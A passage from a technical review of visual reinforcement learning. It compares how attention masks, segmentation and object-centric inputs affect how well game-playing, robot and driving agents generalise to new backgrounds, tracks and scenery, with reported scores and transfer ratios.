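| Dodgeball, with links removed | 13.24 | 10.95 | 0.83 |
| Maze, attention weights | 5.78 | 4.88 | 0.84 |
| Maze, with pixel mask | 6.34 | 4.49 | 0.71 |
| Maze, with links removed | 9.77 | 5.41 | 0.55 |

In Dodgeball, the player mostly needs to see its immediate surroundings, and removing links helped a lot. In the maze, where the route depends on almost the whole image, removing links greatly improved the training score but improved the score on new levels only a little.

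Segmentation divides an image into objects, so the agent doesn't have to learn which pixels belong together. *SegDAC* (Brown and Berseth, 2025) uses pretrained networks to find the objects in each frame and turns each one into a separate token for the policy. Across eight robot tasks, the agent scored 88 per cent higher than the best earlier method under the hardest visual changes. MaDi, which learns a pixel mask from the reward, lost 59 per cent of its normal score. The comparison did not include SGQN, which had scored 747 to MaDi's 632 on the hard background test.

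Separating the objects seems to have mattered more to this success than discarding pixels. The background has its own token, and the tokens for other objects also carry information about the rest of the scene. Limiting the agent to five tokens made it worse on the more complex tasks.

*TaskSense* (2026) suggests that an agent learning sparse attention also needs guidance about what is relevant. Its agent learns sparse attention over an 8-by-8 grid and also learns to infer which action it took between two images. Without the second task, its attention became diffuse. The same guidance may work less well for a driving agent, because turning the wheel moves the whole view, so the agent can infer the action from the trees as easily as from the road.

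*InDRiVE* (2025) also uses segmentation, in this case for driving in the CARLA simulator. Its agent sees only segmented images and succeeded in 75.7 per cent of trials in its training town and 73.2 per cent in a new one, a ratio of 0.97. This test changed the streets, not the weather, and the study does not compare the agent with one that sees ordinary images. Perfect segmentation labels would remove a change of colour before the image reached the policy, so the harder test would be whether a segmentation network still works in fog or darkness.

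*Neuroevolution of Self-Attention Over Proto-Objects* (2025) applies attention to segmented regions in CarRacing. Adding such an agent to the recolouring tests would be useful because its regions can follow the shape of the road.

### When narrower attention does harm

Hiding the background can remove information that becomes essential later, but it made agents far more robust in Pong. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, trained Atari agents on images that showed only the objects. When the Pong opponent stopped moving as the ball came towards the agent, the agent trained this way won by 20 points on average, while the ordinary one lost by about 4.

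In *Riverraid*, where the player flies along a river, the masks hid the river. On the usual course, the masked agents scored between 7,939 and 8,160, slightly more than the unmasked agent's 7,849. They had probably learned the river's course by playing. When the researchers changed the course, the masked agents scored between 2,705 and 2,932, a transfer ratio of about 0.35, while the unmasked agent scored 6,689, a ratio of about 0.85. A racing agent trained on one fixed track could fail in the same way if a mask hid the edges of the road.

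SGQN did poorly in one recoloured scene of a task where a robot arm puts a peg in a box. It scored −72, below the plain agent's −60 and SODA's 17, though it did best in the other two scenes, with 111 and 155. Bertoin and colleagues don't explain the low score, but an agent trained to rely on few pixels may have little else to use when those pixels change. Sun and colleagues found a similar weakness on three robot tasks, where SGQN scored higher than SVEA in training (77 to 66) but lower in the easier test scenes (37 to 49).

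A driving agent may benefit from attending to the scenery as well as the road. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing* (2025) describes an agent for the racing game *Gran Turismo 7* whose attention shifts on straights to the vanishing point, the treeline and the skyline. These cues help it locate itself on the track and anticipate the next turn. Lane markings are less reliable because their position in the image depends on where the car is, and opponents can block them. A mask that kept only the road would remove the treeline and skyline, but an agent that depends on them might perform worse on a track with different scenery.

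Training an agent to produce saliency maps that look sensible to people may not improve transfer. *Enhancing Visual Domain Robustness in Behaviour Cloning via Saliency-Guided Augmentation* (2026) compares robot policies trained by imitation. The policy that used only the current image had the maps closest to human intuition, but two policies that also used earlier images coped better with new backgrounds.
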